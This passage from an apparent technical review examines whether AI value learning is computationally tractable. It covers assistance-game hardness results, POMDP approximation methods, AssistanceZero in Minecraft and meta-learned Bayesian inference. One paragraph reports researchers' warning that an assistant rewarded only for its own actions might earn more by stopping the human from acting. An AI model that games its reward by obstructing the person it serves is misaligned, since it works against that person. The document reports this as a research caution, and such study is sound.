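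This result is stronger evidence for premise 4 than the formula game is, because it rules out good approximations as well as exact solutions. It also applies to sequential assistance games in general, since one signal followed by one response is a very short sequential game. The positive result does not carry over in the same way, because in a sequential game θ stays fixed, evidence about it accumulates, and each action changes the situation in which the players act next. Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi leave long interactions with a fixed preference as an open problem.

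The guarantee also fails if preferences can depend on how the human and assistant behaved earlier. With three preferences and two signals, an adversary who chooses each new preference after seeing the history can hold them to an average reward of at most 1/2, while the best fixed policies in hindsight would have earned at least 2/3. More computation would not help, because the human and assistant choose their policies independently and the adversary exploits their lack of coordination.

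### How much communication agreement takes

A separate line of argument limits how much the parties have to tell each other. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as N agents, some human and some artificial, trying to agree about M tasks. Each task has an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them have expected scores within ε of each other on every task. In the worst case, this takes at least on the order of

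M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". For value learning, the formula supports this much less strongly than the wording suggests. An assistance game has one task and two agents, so with ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 27 bits, ignoring constant factors. A million tasks would need about 27 million bits, or a few megabytes. The number of bits becomes exponential only if the number of tasks or agents does, for example if every state of a large world needs its own objective.

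The proof also uses separate tasks, so agreement on one doesn't help with the next. Value learning usually assumes that what is learned in one task carries over to others. If a reward has 20 weights, learning them settles the person's preferences in every task that involves the same features. In the Minecraft game, a short message of about 1,330 bits is enough to single out one of 10^400 houses, but the computation needed to use it is difficult.

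Nayebi proves a larger bound for agents who start with different priors and use a particular kind of protocol to reconcile them:

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε))

Here D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the priors are. The extra term could be large for real people and assistants, since D is often enormous. But in an assistance game both players know the same prior, so ν = 0 and the extra term is zero.

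Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, who estimate each other's expectations by sampling. Even for two agents with a common prior and one task, the upper bound on the number of operations far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. But the bound applies to one protocol, and other methods may need far fewer operations.

Protocols of this type also have a lower bound. If two priors differ only by a probability of about e^(−D), the agents need on the order of e^D samples to find the difference. Nayebi worries that sampling will miss rare states with very high losses. But because scores lie between 0 and 1, a difference this small changes the prior expected score by at most about e^(−D). The difference matters only if the losses are so extreme that ε has to be equally small.

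The number of agents could matter more when an assistant serves many people, since N² comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree. One assistant and 1,000 people form about 500,000 pairs. But if the assistant only needs to learn what each person wants, it can do so in 1,000 separate conversations, and the people do not have to agree with each other.

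## Approximate planning over beliefs

The hardness results rule out guarantees for every instance, but an engineer only needs a planner that does well on the problems an assistant will meet. Value learning is attractive mainly because it gives an unsure assistant a reason to ask, watch and wait. Contrary to premise 5, an approximate planner may keep this advantage, depending on which part of the calculation it leaves out.

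### Planning at a sample of beliefs

Exact planning keeps a list of plans that includes a best plan for every possible belief. Point-based value iteration keeps only the plans that are best at a chosen sample of beliefs, B. In each round, the algorithm does the following for every belief b in B:

1. For each first action and each observation that might follow, it finds the existing plan that is worth most from the resulting belief.
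2. It joins these into one longer plan per first action.
3. It keeps the longer plan with the highest value at b and discards the rest.

With two actions, two observations and 100 existing plans, an exact update produces 2 × 100² = 20,000 plans before discarding any. A point-based update with 100 sampled beliefs keeps at most 100 plans, no matter how many times it is repeated.

The method works because a plan that is best at one belief is usually good at similar beliefs. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, proved that, for any horizon, the error in the value is at most

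(R_max − R_min) × δ_B / (1 − γ)²

where δ_B is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest one in B, adding up the absolute differences in probability. The proof compares two plans. A plan's total reward always lies between R_min/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so using the plan from a belief δ_B away loses at most (R_max − R_min) × δ_B/(1 − γ) in one round. The second factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up the losses over all rounds.

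If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, an error of at most 0.1 requires δ_B = 0.001. For the commuter who wants either scenery or speed, that takes about 1,000 evenly spaced beliefs. The number of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of goals, as with the grids in the earlier section on planning.

However, the bound also holds if B covers only the beliefs the assistant can reach from its starting belief. Pineau and colleagues therefore add points to B by simulating one step from beliefs already in it. Choosing points at random worked reasonably well on problems with fewer than 20 states but poorly on those with more than 100. Their better methods handled problems with about 1,000 states.

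### How many beliefs the planner has to cover

In the Tag benchmark, a robot chases a target around a grid of 29 cells. The robot always knows its own position but sees the target only when they are in the same cell. The problem has 870 states, which made it one of the largest POMDPs anyone had attempted when it was introduced. Two years later, a point-based algorithm found an approximate solution in less than a minute.

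In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, Hsu, Lee and Rong explain the difficulty of approximate planning with the covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius δ that together contain every reachable belief. They prove that the time to approximate the value of the starting belief grows roughly with the square of this number. Their algorithm searches forward, and when it reaches a belief close to one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses the earlier value.

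Tag has a smaller covering number than its 870 states suggest because the robot's own position is never in doubt. The same is true of value learning, where the assistant sees everything except θ. Applied to value learning, their bound on the covering number is

|S| × (|Θ| / δ)^|Θ|

where |S| is the number of visible situations. Making the world larger only multiplies the bound, whereas adding candidates for θ increases the exponent.

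The number of balls needed can be far below this bound. In the commuter example with β = 1, each morning multiplies or divides the odds on scenery by e. Starting from even odds, the assistant can reach only the odds …, 1/e, 1, e, e², …, and it is nearly certain after a net difference of eight mornings. With δ = 0.001, 17 balls cover every belief it can reach, compared with about 1,000 for all possible beliefs.

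A fixed θ also makes the order of the evidence irrelevant. Suppose a person faces the same choice among five actions 20 times. There are about 9.5 × 10^13 possible sequences, but only 10,626 possible tallies of how often the person chose each action, and the tally determines the belief. The number of tallies doesn't depend on the number of candidates for θ, so 625 candidates, which are far too many for a grid over all beliefs, may be manageable here. The saving shrinks when the person faces many different choices, because the assistant needs a separate tally for each.

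*Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that, on several small benchmarks, the covering number predicts difficulty far better than the number of states does. But for planning to be easy, the covering number has to be small for all reachable beliefs, including those that only a poor plan would reach. Hsu and colleagues proved that approximating the value is still NP-hard if the covering number is small only for beliefs that arise under an optimal plan. The problem becomes easy again if someone supplies a set of points that covers those beliefs, so the difficulty lies in finding which beliefs to cover.

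### Searching by simulation

When there are too many beliefs to cover, the planner can simulate possible futures from its current belief and concentrate on the promising ones. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, do this with an algorithm called POMCP. It builds a tree of possible histories, each a sequence of actions and observations, by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a state at random from the current belief.
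2. Simulate forward from that state. At each history h already in the tree, choose the action a with the highest V(ha) + c × √(log N(h) / N(ha)).
3. On reaching a history outside the tree, add it and choose the remaining actions by a simple rule, such as picking at random.
4. Update the average reward of every history the simulation passed through.

V(ha) is the total reward after taking action a at h, averaged over the search so far, and N is the number of visits. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, scaled by the constant c. This is Monte Carlo tree search, which had already succeeded in the board game Go.

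The algorithm stores the belief as a set of sampled states, called particles. After each real observation, it simulates the last step from randomly chosen particles and keeps the results that match what it observed. It needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities. Silver and Veness used it on a version of the game Battleship with about 10^18 states and a partially observable Pac-Man with about 10^56.

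Silver and Veness proved that the search converges to the optimal plan for any finite horizon, provided that the belief is correct. In practice, the belief may be wrong and convergence may be slow. Like the positions of the hidden ships in Battleship, θ never changes, so once the last particle with the true θ is lost, simulating further steps cannot bring it back. They suggest adding random variation to the particles, which helps only if the variations include plausible goals. In Minecraft, for example, a few thousand random houses would almost certainly not include the one the player has in mind.

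Asmuth and Littman point out in *Learning is planning* (2012) that a related search may need one simulation for every possible sequence of actions. The worst case is a combination lock, where no partial sequence gives a clue to the right one. A lock with two actions and 66 steps would need about 7 × 10^19 simulations. They prove that their planner acts nearly Bayes-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps, but they assume far fewer simulations are enough, which they call "theoretically dubious but practically reasonable".

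*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) adapts POMCP to Bayes-adaptive MDPs, in which the agent does not know how the world responds to its actions. The paper's algorithm, BAMCP, draws one complete model of the world from the posterior at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout, so it never applies Bayes' rule inside the search tree.

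The simulations still produce the right beliefs. Suppose the assistant gives scenery and speed a probability of 0.5 each and runs 1,000 simulations of the next morning. About 500 of them draw a scenery-lover, who takes the scenic road in about 365. The other 500 or so draw someone in a hurry, who takes it in about 135. So about 73% of the simulations that pass through the history "scenic" contain a scenery-lover, which matches the posterior.

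BAMCP also saves computation by sampling only the parts of the model that a simulation uses. A simulation of someone building a wall would not need to sample the roof, as long as the prior allows parts to be sampled one at a time.

Guez and colleagues proved that BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal plan. With at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, it scored 965 in a maze, compared with 671 for the best other algorithm they tested. On a 10 × 10 grid, it scored 32.7, compared with 21.8 for the next best. On an easier problem, it matched the best other algorithm. These tests had known rewards and unknown dynamics. In value learning, the sampled model would be a value of θ, which determines both the reward and how the person responds.

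Both searches still account for the value of future information. If asking a question leads to better choices later, simulations that begin with that question will have a higher average reward.

### Shortcuts that never ask

Some cheaper methods drop this value. The best known is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced. It solves the ordinary MDP for each θ and averages the results:

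Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) × Q*(s, a; θ)

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that this amounts to assuming that all uncertainty disappears after one step. With 625 candidates, the assistant solves 625 MDPs and never plans over beliefs. The resulting value is never below the optimal value, because knowing θ can't make the assistant do worse.

Posterior sampling takes even less computation. The assistant draws one θ from its posterior, acts as though it were true, and draws again later. Asmuth and Littman describe how this can drive exploration when an agent learns about its world by trial and error, because an uncertain agent draws varied models and so tries varied actions. An assistant in value learning does not see its reward, so acting on the wrong θ teaches it something only if the person reacts.

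The holiday booking shows the problem. After one scenic morning, the assistant gives scenery a probability of 0.73. It has ten days left to book and no more mornings to watch, because the commuter is on leave. Each day it can book a train, ask the commuter what they want, or wait. Asking takes a day and costs 0.2 in total. Waiting costs 0.02 a day because fares rise.

| Method | What the assistant does | Expected result |
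|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal plan | Asks, then books the right train | 0.80 |
| Average reward, no learning | Books the panoramic line | 0.73 |
| Posterior sampling | Books the train for a randomly drawn goal | 0.61 |
| QMDP | Waits nine days, then books the panoramic line | 0.55 |

QMDP values waiting at 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 because it assumes that the goal will be known tomorrow. By the same calculation, asking is worth 0.8 and booking 0.73. The next day nothing has changed, so the assistant keeps waiting until the deadline forces it to guess. Posterior sampling never asks either, because for any particular goal the best action is to book the matching train at once.

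*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives a similar example, in which QMDP prefers a useless action to guessing. It also considers the fast informed bound, a refinement that assumes the planner learns each state one step late. Hauskrecht proved that this bound is never looser than QMDP's. In value learning the two bounds are equal, because θ does not change and learning it a step late is as good as learning it on time.

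*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) states a general theorem about planners that rely on MDP solutions. If an action provides information but would never be worth taking with full knowledge of the state, these planners lose at least the value of the information minus its cost. In the booking example, the information is worth 0.27 and costs 0.2, so the loss is at least 0.07. QMDP doesn't always lose this much. If the assistant could only book or ask, QMDP would rate asking at 0.8 and choose it, although its calculation assumes that any other action that postponed the booking would provide just as much information.

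Premise 5 is therefore right about these two shortcuts, since asking useful questions is one of the main things an uncertain assistant is supposed to do. The same conclusion does not follow for point-based planning or tree search, which approximate the value of information instead of leaving it out.

### AssistanceZero

None of the methods so far could plan directly with 10^400 candidates for θ. Laidlaw and colleagues built AssistanceZero to do so in their Minecraft game. Only the human player sees the house design. Both players can move, place or break a block, or do nothing, but they cannot talk. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment. The reward is 1 for a correct placement or removal and -1 for an incorrect one. The houses come from a dataset that people built in an earlier project, and the tests use houses the assistant never saw in training.

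Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that learns by trial and error without planning. An assistant trained with PPO could build a house when it was given the design but helped little when it wasn't. The standard version built 0.0% of the goal, and the best of three modified versions built 7.2%. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed or broke was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Two of the modified versions rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from acting.

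AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that combines tree search with a neural network and plays Go and chess better than any human. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and the score. In an assistance game, both the human's next action and the reward depend on θ, so the network has to predict them. It takes the history h as input and has four outputs, or heads:

- a policy head, which gives a probability for each assistant action
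- a value head, which estimates the total future reward
- a reward-parameter head, which gives the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- a human-action head, which gives the probability of each action the human might take next

The search looks ahead from the current history. At each step it picks the assistant action with the highest

Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

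where π comes from the policy head and N(h) is the total number of earlier visits. The second term favours actions that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The search then draws a human action from the human-action head, adds both actions to the history, and runs the network again to get new predictions. When it reaches a new history, it uses the value head's estimate instead of simulating to the end.

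The expected reward is the average reward over θ, weighted by the probabilities from the reward-parameter head. For example, if the head gives a 70% chance that a block should go and a 30% chance that it should stay, breaking it has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

During training, the assistant plays with a simulated human whose goal the training program knows. The network minimises the average over time steps of

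λ₁ KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V − G)² − λ₃ log p(θ | h) + λ₄ KL(p ‖ p_old) − λ₅ log p(a_H | h)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions. The first term trains the policy head to match the search's choices, and the second trains the value head to match G, the total reward that followed. The third penalises the network for giving a low probability to the true house, and the fifth for giving a low probability to the human's next action. The fourth keeps the prediction p about the house close to p_old, the prediction the network made when it first processed that history. Without this term, the network overfitted to recent houses and the assistant's share of the building fell from about 25% to 18%.

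These are the results with a simulated human that imitates real players:

| Assistant | Share of goal completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in use | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

### Tests with real players

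An assistant that works with a simulated human may fail with real ones, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior. They recorded five people over 18 games, and in half of the games an experienced player acted as the assistant. Models that chose actions only to finish the house efficiently, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people do. They also produced the worst assistants. Models trained to imitate the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise used imitation to guide a search for rewarding actions. After ten minutes it had completed 75% of the house, compared with 80% for real players.

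The main study used an assistant trained with this human model and had 16 participants. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with a fine-tuned model, in varying orders. The fine-tuned model had first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions and then to imitate the expert assistant, much as developers train a chatbot on examples of good answers.

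Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned model and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The study is small, and the fine-tuned model's low score is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. That model had only nine games with the expert to imitate, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings to make the best use of them. They did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage in training a chatbot, because it was unclear how people should judge a single step such as moving left.

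### Why it scales

The first reason is that AssistanceZero stores its belief as 11,000 separate block probabilities instead of one probability for each complete house, so it cannot express how blocks depend on each other. If a house is equally likely to be all wood or all brick, each wall block gets a probability of 0.5 for wood and 0.5 for brick, the same as if the builder had tossed a coin for every block.

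This loses no accuracy in calculating the immediate reward. The reward for placing or breaking a block depends only on what belongs at that position, so its expected value depends only on the probabilities there. Dependence between blocks matters when new evidence arrives, and the network handles this by recomputing all 11,000 probabilities from the whole history. After the player places a wooden block, for example, the network can raise the probability of wood everywhere. This approximates Bayes' rule without listing complete houses.

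The search also benefits, because it updates the belief after each simulated human action. Unlike QMDP, it can therefore value an action partly for what the assistant would learn from it. A goal whose value depended on many blocks together, such as a house that is worthless unless its walls are all the same colour, would be harder because separate probabilities would not be enough to calculate the reward.

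AssistanceZero's second simplification is to keep the human model fixed while the assistant trains. This turns the two-player game into a POMDP with one decision-maker, so training never has to consider rules that cover every θ, as the coordinator in the previous section did. Malik and colleagues' planner solves the full game, but only for short lists of goals. Because the human model is fixed, AssistanceZero does not work out how the human could best teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the human's best strategy generally depends on the assistant's current beliefs. A model that imitates recorded players captures this only to the extent that those players adapted to the assistant's beliefs.

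Third, almost all of the computation happens in training. The assistant trained on about eight million time steps and used 100 simulations for each decision. Once trained, it did just as well without search, taking its actions directly from the policy head, so the network had already learned what the search could add. But it needed memory. In a separate test without the recurrent layers that carry information from earlier steps, the assistant's net contribution was about zero (−0.6%). So the assistant still depends on evidence about the goal, even when it does no explicit planning.

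The game itself also makes helping easier. Every human action is evidence of the intended design, houses resemble each other, digging a foundation requires hardly any knowledge of the design, and wrong blocks are easy to remove. Similarly, in Fern and Tadepalli's helper-action MDP, a simple rule was enough because mistakes did little harm. AssistanceZero has no comparable guarantee, and since nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal plan for this game, it is unclear how close 27% is to the best possible.

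The result is good evidence that value learning can scale beyond a handful of goals. It is weaker evidence against premise 5, because the assistant cannot ask questions, has no off switch to protect, and can do little harm by acting too soon.

### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the same approach could train a language model, though they did not build this system. Chat messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of the task. One language model would play the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would gain by asking about anything unclear.

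*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a related idea called REVOIR. It defines a conversational assistance game in which θ is the user's intent, expressed in ordinary language, and the assistant can talk to the user as well as act. The reward is the value of the final outcome minus penalties for making the user read questions, write answers and put up with wrong actions. Users can set these penalties, which work like the 0.2 for asking in the booking example. Like AssistanceZero, REVOIR fixes a model of the user, which turns the game into a POMDP.

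Language models may not ask clarifying questions without such a method. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on tasks in which a person had goals unknown to the robot helping them. None of the models asked a clarifying question, but the prompts told them to name all the person's goals in a single answer, which gave them little reason to ask.

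## Learning to infer: how training can replace Bayes' rule

AssistanceZero's network outputs 11,000 block probabilities after every move, although nobody programmed it to apply Bayes' rule. It learned to do this from simulated games that penalized it whenever it gave the true house a low probability. Researchers call this amortized inference, which means training a network to output beliefs or predictions directly, so that the computation used for training is spread over every later use. Suppose exact inference takes ten minutes per person, while training a network takes 1,000 hours and running it takes a few milliseconds. The network then saves time overall after about 6,000 people.

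The training program only has to simulate people with different goals. It never computes the normalising constant Z, the sum over every possible θ that makes exact inference so computationally demanding. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe this as turning a hard problem of probabilistic inference into curve fitting.

### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

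Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw θ from the prior.
2. Generate a sequence of observations from P(x | θ).
3. At each step, have the network predict the next observation x from the history h, and charge it −log q(x | h), where q(x | h) is the probability it gave to what actually happened.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total charge.

The network's penalty for each prediction is the log loss. It is 0.11 if the network gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The network is never given θ.

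Among all the training sequences that begin with h, the share that came from a particular θ is P(θ | h), the posterior. The next observation after h therefore has probability

p(x | h) = Σ P(θ | h) × P(x | θ, h)

where the sum runs over θ. This is the posterior predictive, the prediction for the next observation averaged over the posterior. The network's average loss after h is −Σ p log q, summed over the possible observations. If it predicted p itself, the loss would be −Σ p log p. The difference is

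Σ p log(p/q)

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. It is never negative, because log y is at most y − 1:

−Σ p log(p/q) = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

Equality holds only when q = p, so the predictor with the lowest expected loss is exactly the posterior predictive. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) show this with the same inequality in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*.

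The same argument applies to θ itself. If the true θ is available during training and the loss is −log q(θ | h), the network minimizes its expected loss by outputting the posterior. AssistanceZero's loss contains a term of this kind, so the ideal output for each block is its exact posterior probability.

For value learning, it matters whether a network infers the parameters of a task or outputs only predictions. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Iterative Amortized Inference* and note that when a method outputs only predictions, it is hard to tell which part of the network's activity represents the task. An assistant that perfectly predicts which road a commuter will take next still needs some way to work out which train the commuter would like.

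### Two priors, two predictions

Suppose each training sequence consists of flips of one coin, and θ is the coin's probability of landing heads. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the posterior predictive for heads is

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After three heads in four flips, this gives 4/6, or 0.67.

Now suppose that half the coins have θ = 0.2 and half have θ = 0.8. In a million training sequences, the 0.8 coins produce the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads about 51,200 times, and the 0.2 coins produce it about 3,200 times. About 41,600 of these 54,400 sequences, a proportion of 0.76, continue with heads. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After this sequence, the 0.8 coin is 16 times as likely as the 0.2 coin, so the probability of heads is (16/17) × 0.8 + (1/17) × 0.2 ≈ 0.76. A network that learns how often heads follows this sequence has learned the posterior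 predictive probability of heads without calculating a posterior.

| Heads seen | Prediction, uniform prior | Prediction, coins of 0.2 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 52 of 100 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The prior comes only from the choice of training tasks, so changing it requires changing the tasks and retraining the network.

A network can make these predictions only if it has memory. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten flips with unknown coins. An ideal predictor needs only the number of heads and the number of tails, so "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" should leave it in the same state. The 2,047 possible histories of up to ten flips therefore reduce to 66 pairs of counts. Ortega and colleagues plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions and found a grid very similar to the grid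 of counts. They warn that some tasks lack this regularity, so the number of histories the network must tell apart grows exponentially with their length.

### From predictions to decisions

Ortega and colleagues call this approach memory-based meta-learning, where meta-learning means training a system across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. They extend the approach to decisions in two ways, which differ greatly for an assistant.

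One way to train a network to infer θ is to have it imitate experts who know θ. The network sees only the history at each step, but training scores its output against what an expert would do. The best output is the average of the experts' choices, weighted by the posterior. This is posterior sampling, so in the holiday booking the trained network would never ask the commuter anything, because experts who already know the goal never ask.

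A network trained by imitation can also mistake its own actions for evidence about what the commuter wants. In recordings, experts book the panoramic line only for commuters who love scenery, so a network trained on them could book that line by chance and then infer that the commuter loves scenery. Ortega and colleagues avoid this mistake by letting the network choose the actions during training and using the expert only to score them.

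The other way is to train for reward. A Bayes-optimal plan maximises the average reward over tasks drawn from the prior, so the best policy that depends only on the history is Bayes-optimal by definition. This policy asks the commuter, because episodes that begin with the question earn more on average. Nobody knows the optimal policy in advance, so the network has no expert to copy. It has to estimate the value of each action under its current policy while that policy is still improving. In Ortega and colleagues' version, the network begins by acting at random and gradually shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. They call this far more challenging than learning to imitate.

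In VariBAD, a method that Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues published in 2020, one network turns the history into an approximate belief about the task, and another chooses actions based on that belief and the visible state. The first network is trained to form beliefs that help predict future states and rewards. An agent looking for a hidden goal on a grid can learn to search the squares it has not yet visited, whereas posterior sampling would pick one possible location at a time and walk straight to it. At a much larger scale, the Adaptive Agent, which Genewein and colleagues cite, trained on 25 billion distinct tasks in simulated 3D worlds and adapts to new ones within a few minutes.

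A system may also learn to adapt without anyone intending it to. Ortega and colleagues consider a system with finitely many memory states that reads one endless stream of data. It must return to some state infinitely often, and the stretches of data between returns to that state act as separate tasks. Ordinary training on the stream then amounts to meta-learning, and the system's designers cannot easily control what it learns to adapt to.

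### Comparing trained networks with exact agents

The theory describes a perfectly trained network. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how close real training comes to this ideal, using 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten, the network predicted coin flips, three-way choices or continuous quantities. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown average payoffs and must balance trying both against using the one that seems better. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

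They trained ten recurrent networks per task and compared them with exact Bayesian agents over 500 episodes. On prediction tasks, they measured the divergence between the networks' probabilities and the exact agents' probabilities. On bandit tasks, they compared rewards, since several policies can be equally good. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the exact agents. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training but ended up behaving the same way.

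Mikulik and colleagues then asked whether the networks also compute in the same way. In computer science, one machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first that gives the same outputs, and the two states still correspond after each new input. To test for this, Mikulik and colleagues fed the same inputs to both agents, trained a small network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's, and checked whether the translated states produced the right outputs.

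Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked very well, but translating back was less accurate on some tasks. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks store more information than the task requires. For example, "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" give the Bayesian agent the same counts but can leave a network in two different states, and a single set of counts cannot translate into both.

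The successful translation, from the network's memory to the Bayesian agent's counts, is weaker evidence of shared structure than it may seem. Mikulik and colleagues observed in the bandit tasks that even an untrained network often keeps enough of its input for a translator to recover the counts. If a trained network's outputs already match the Bayesian agent's, and its memory contains the counts, the translated outputs will match too. The reverse translation is more demanding because the network has to continue correctly from a state supplied by the translator.

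*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) repeats the test on a two-armed bandit. Networks that also learned to predict what they would observe next matched the exact beliefs more closely than networks trained only for reward, and had the lowest errors in both directions. This supports the design of AssistanceZero, which trains its network to predict the house and the human's next action as well as to earn reward.

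### Harder inference and changing priors

Genewein and colleagues made the inference harder by changing the coin at hidden times. After each flip, an exact predictor must account for every way of dividing the sequence into stretches with different coins. For 256 flips, there are about 6 × 10^76 ways. But for certain priors over the switching times, known algorithms compute the exact prediction efficiently, which gave them a standard of comparison.

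Several kinds of network, including transformers, were trained and then tested on 10,000 new sequences. The best run of nearly every kind came close to the exact algorithm, although simple recurrent networks did slightly worse under one of the priors. The networks were given no explicit information about switching times or how to average over them.

Still, all these experiments used tasks for which an efficient exact algorithm already existed, because the comparison required one. They show that training can find a fast Bayesian solution when there is one, but leave open what it finds otherwise. Both groups acknowledge that they cannot make the same comparison on more complex tasks.

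To build a prior-data fitted network, researchers generate many artificial datasets from a chosen prior and train a network to predict a missing value in each dataset from the other examples. The trained network can then take a new dataset as input and make predictions in a single pass, without fitting a Bayesian model to it. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) point out in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* that the training prior is fixed in the weights, although in practice it may need to differ between users or settings.

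Their remedy is to show the network 20 related datasets, which reveal the prior that applies, before the one it has to predict. An assistant could likewise look at the records of 20 other commuters before meeting a new one. On regression problems with eight inputs, the network closely matched a Bayesian model that inferred the prior from the same data. On more complicated priors, it reached comparable accuracy orders of magnitude faster than sampling. The related datasets helped most when the new dataset was small. In a yes-or-no prediction task, a network without them fell short of the exact answer with five examples but eventually caught up with 20.

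### What happens to the hardness theorems

A trained network can answer in milliseconds without contradicting the theorems about intractable inference and planning, because the log-loss argument identifies the best predictor but doesn't limit how large it is or how long it takes to find. Mikulik and colleagues trained their bandit agents for 100 million steps, while an exact plan for 20 pulls of two levers with win-or-lose outcomes only has to cover about 10,000 combinations of wins and losses. Amortization saved no computation there, but it is useful when an exact calculation would be long and many people will use the result.

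The shortage of matching samples that makes Bayesian inference hard to approximate also affects training. After even 20 choices, a person's exact history will probably not appear in the training data, so the network has to generalise from similar histories. This works well only if similar histories lead to similar beliefs, or if the network has found some other regularity in the tasks.

Training also offers a different guarantee. The hardness theorems in the earlier sections rule out algorithms that succeed on every instance, while training minimises the average loss over the training tasks. If a network is nearly perfect except on one task in 10,000, where its loss is 5 higher than it should be, the average rises by only 0.0005. Fern and Tadepalli's instances, in which a person tosses coins instead of pursuing their goal, could be among these rare failures.

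Training may fail to achieve even a low average loss. Suppose θ is the secret key of a cipher and the observations are bits of its output. With unlimited computing power, a predictor could soon identify the key and predict almost every later bit, so the posterior predictive has a loss near 0. If the cipher is secure, no network of practical size does noticeably better than guessing, which has a loss of 0.69 per bit. Human behaviour is much more regular than a cipher's output, which is a reason to expect training to work better there, but the log-loss theorem does not imply that regularity.

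The theorems about algorithms do not quite settle whether enough training could produce a network that solves every instance, because the weights might store information that no fast algorithm could compute. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave this possibility open. For POMDPs, *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* concludes that an optimal policy most likely has no implementation that runs in polynomial time and memory, even after unlimited precomputation.

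The reason comes from a theorem that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published in 1980. Take the game in which a planner and an opponent take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and suppose that for each size of game some network of polynomial size can correctly label every position as a win or a loss for the planner. Then the planner can win exactly when there is a network that labels the starting position a win, labels every finished game correctly, and labels every other position consistently with the positions one move later. Any network that meets these conditions must label every position correctly. Deciding whether one exists is a game of only two moves, in which one player picks a network and the other picks a position at which to run a quick check. Every problem in PSPACE would therefore reduce to a two-move game, which complexity theorists strongly doubt is possible.

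Networks can still be useful despite this. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who believes that P ≠ NP, writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that P ≠ NP could hold even if neural networks work well on the problems people care about. Kwisthout and colleagues asked anyone who claims that a Bayesian model scales to state which restriction makes it tractable. For a trained network, the restriction is implicit in the choice of training tasks, and usually nobody can state it or prove that it is enough.

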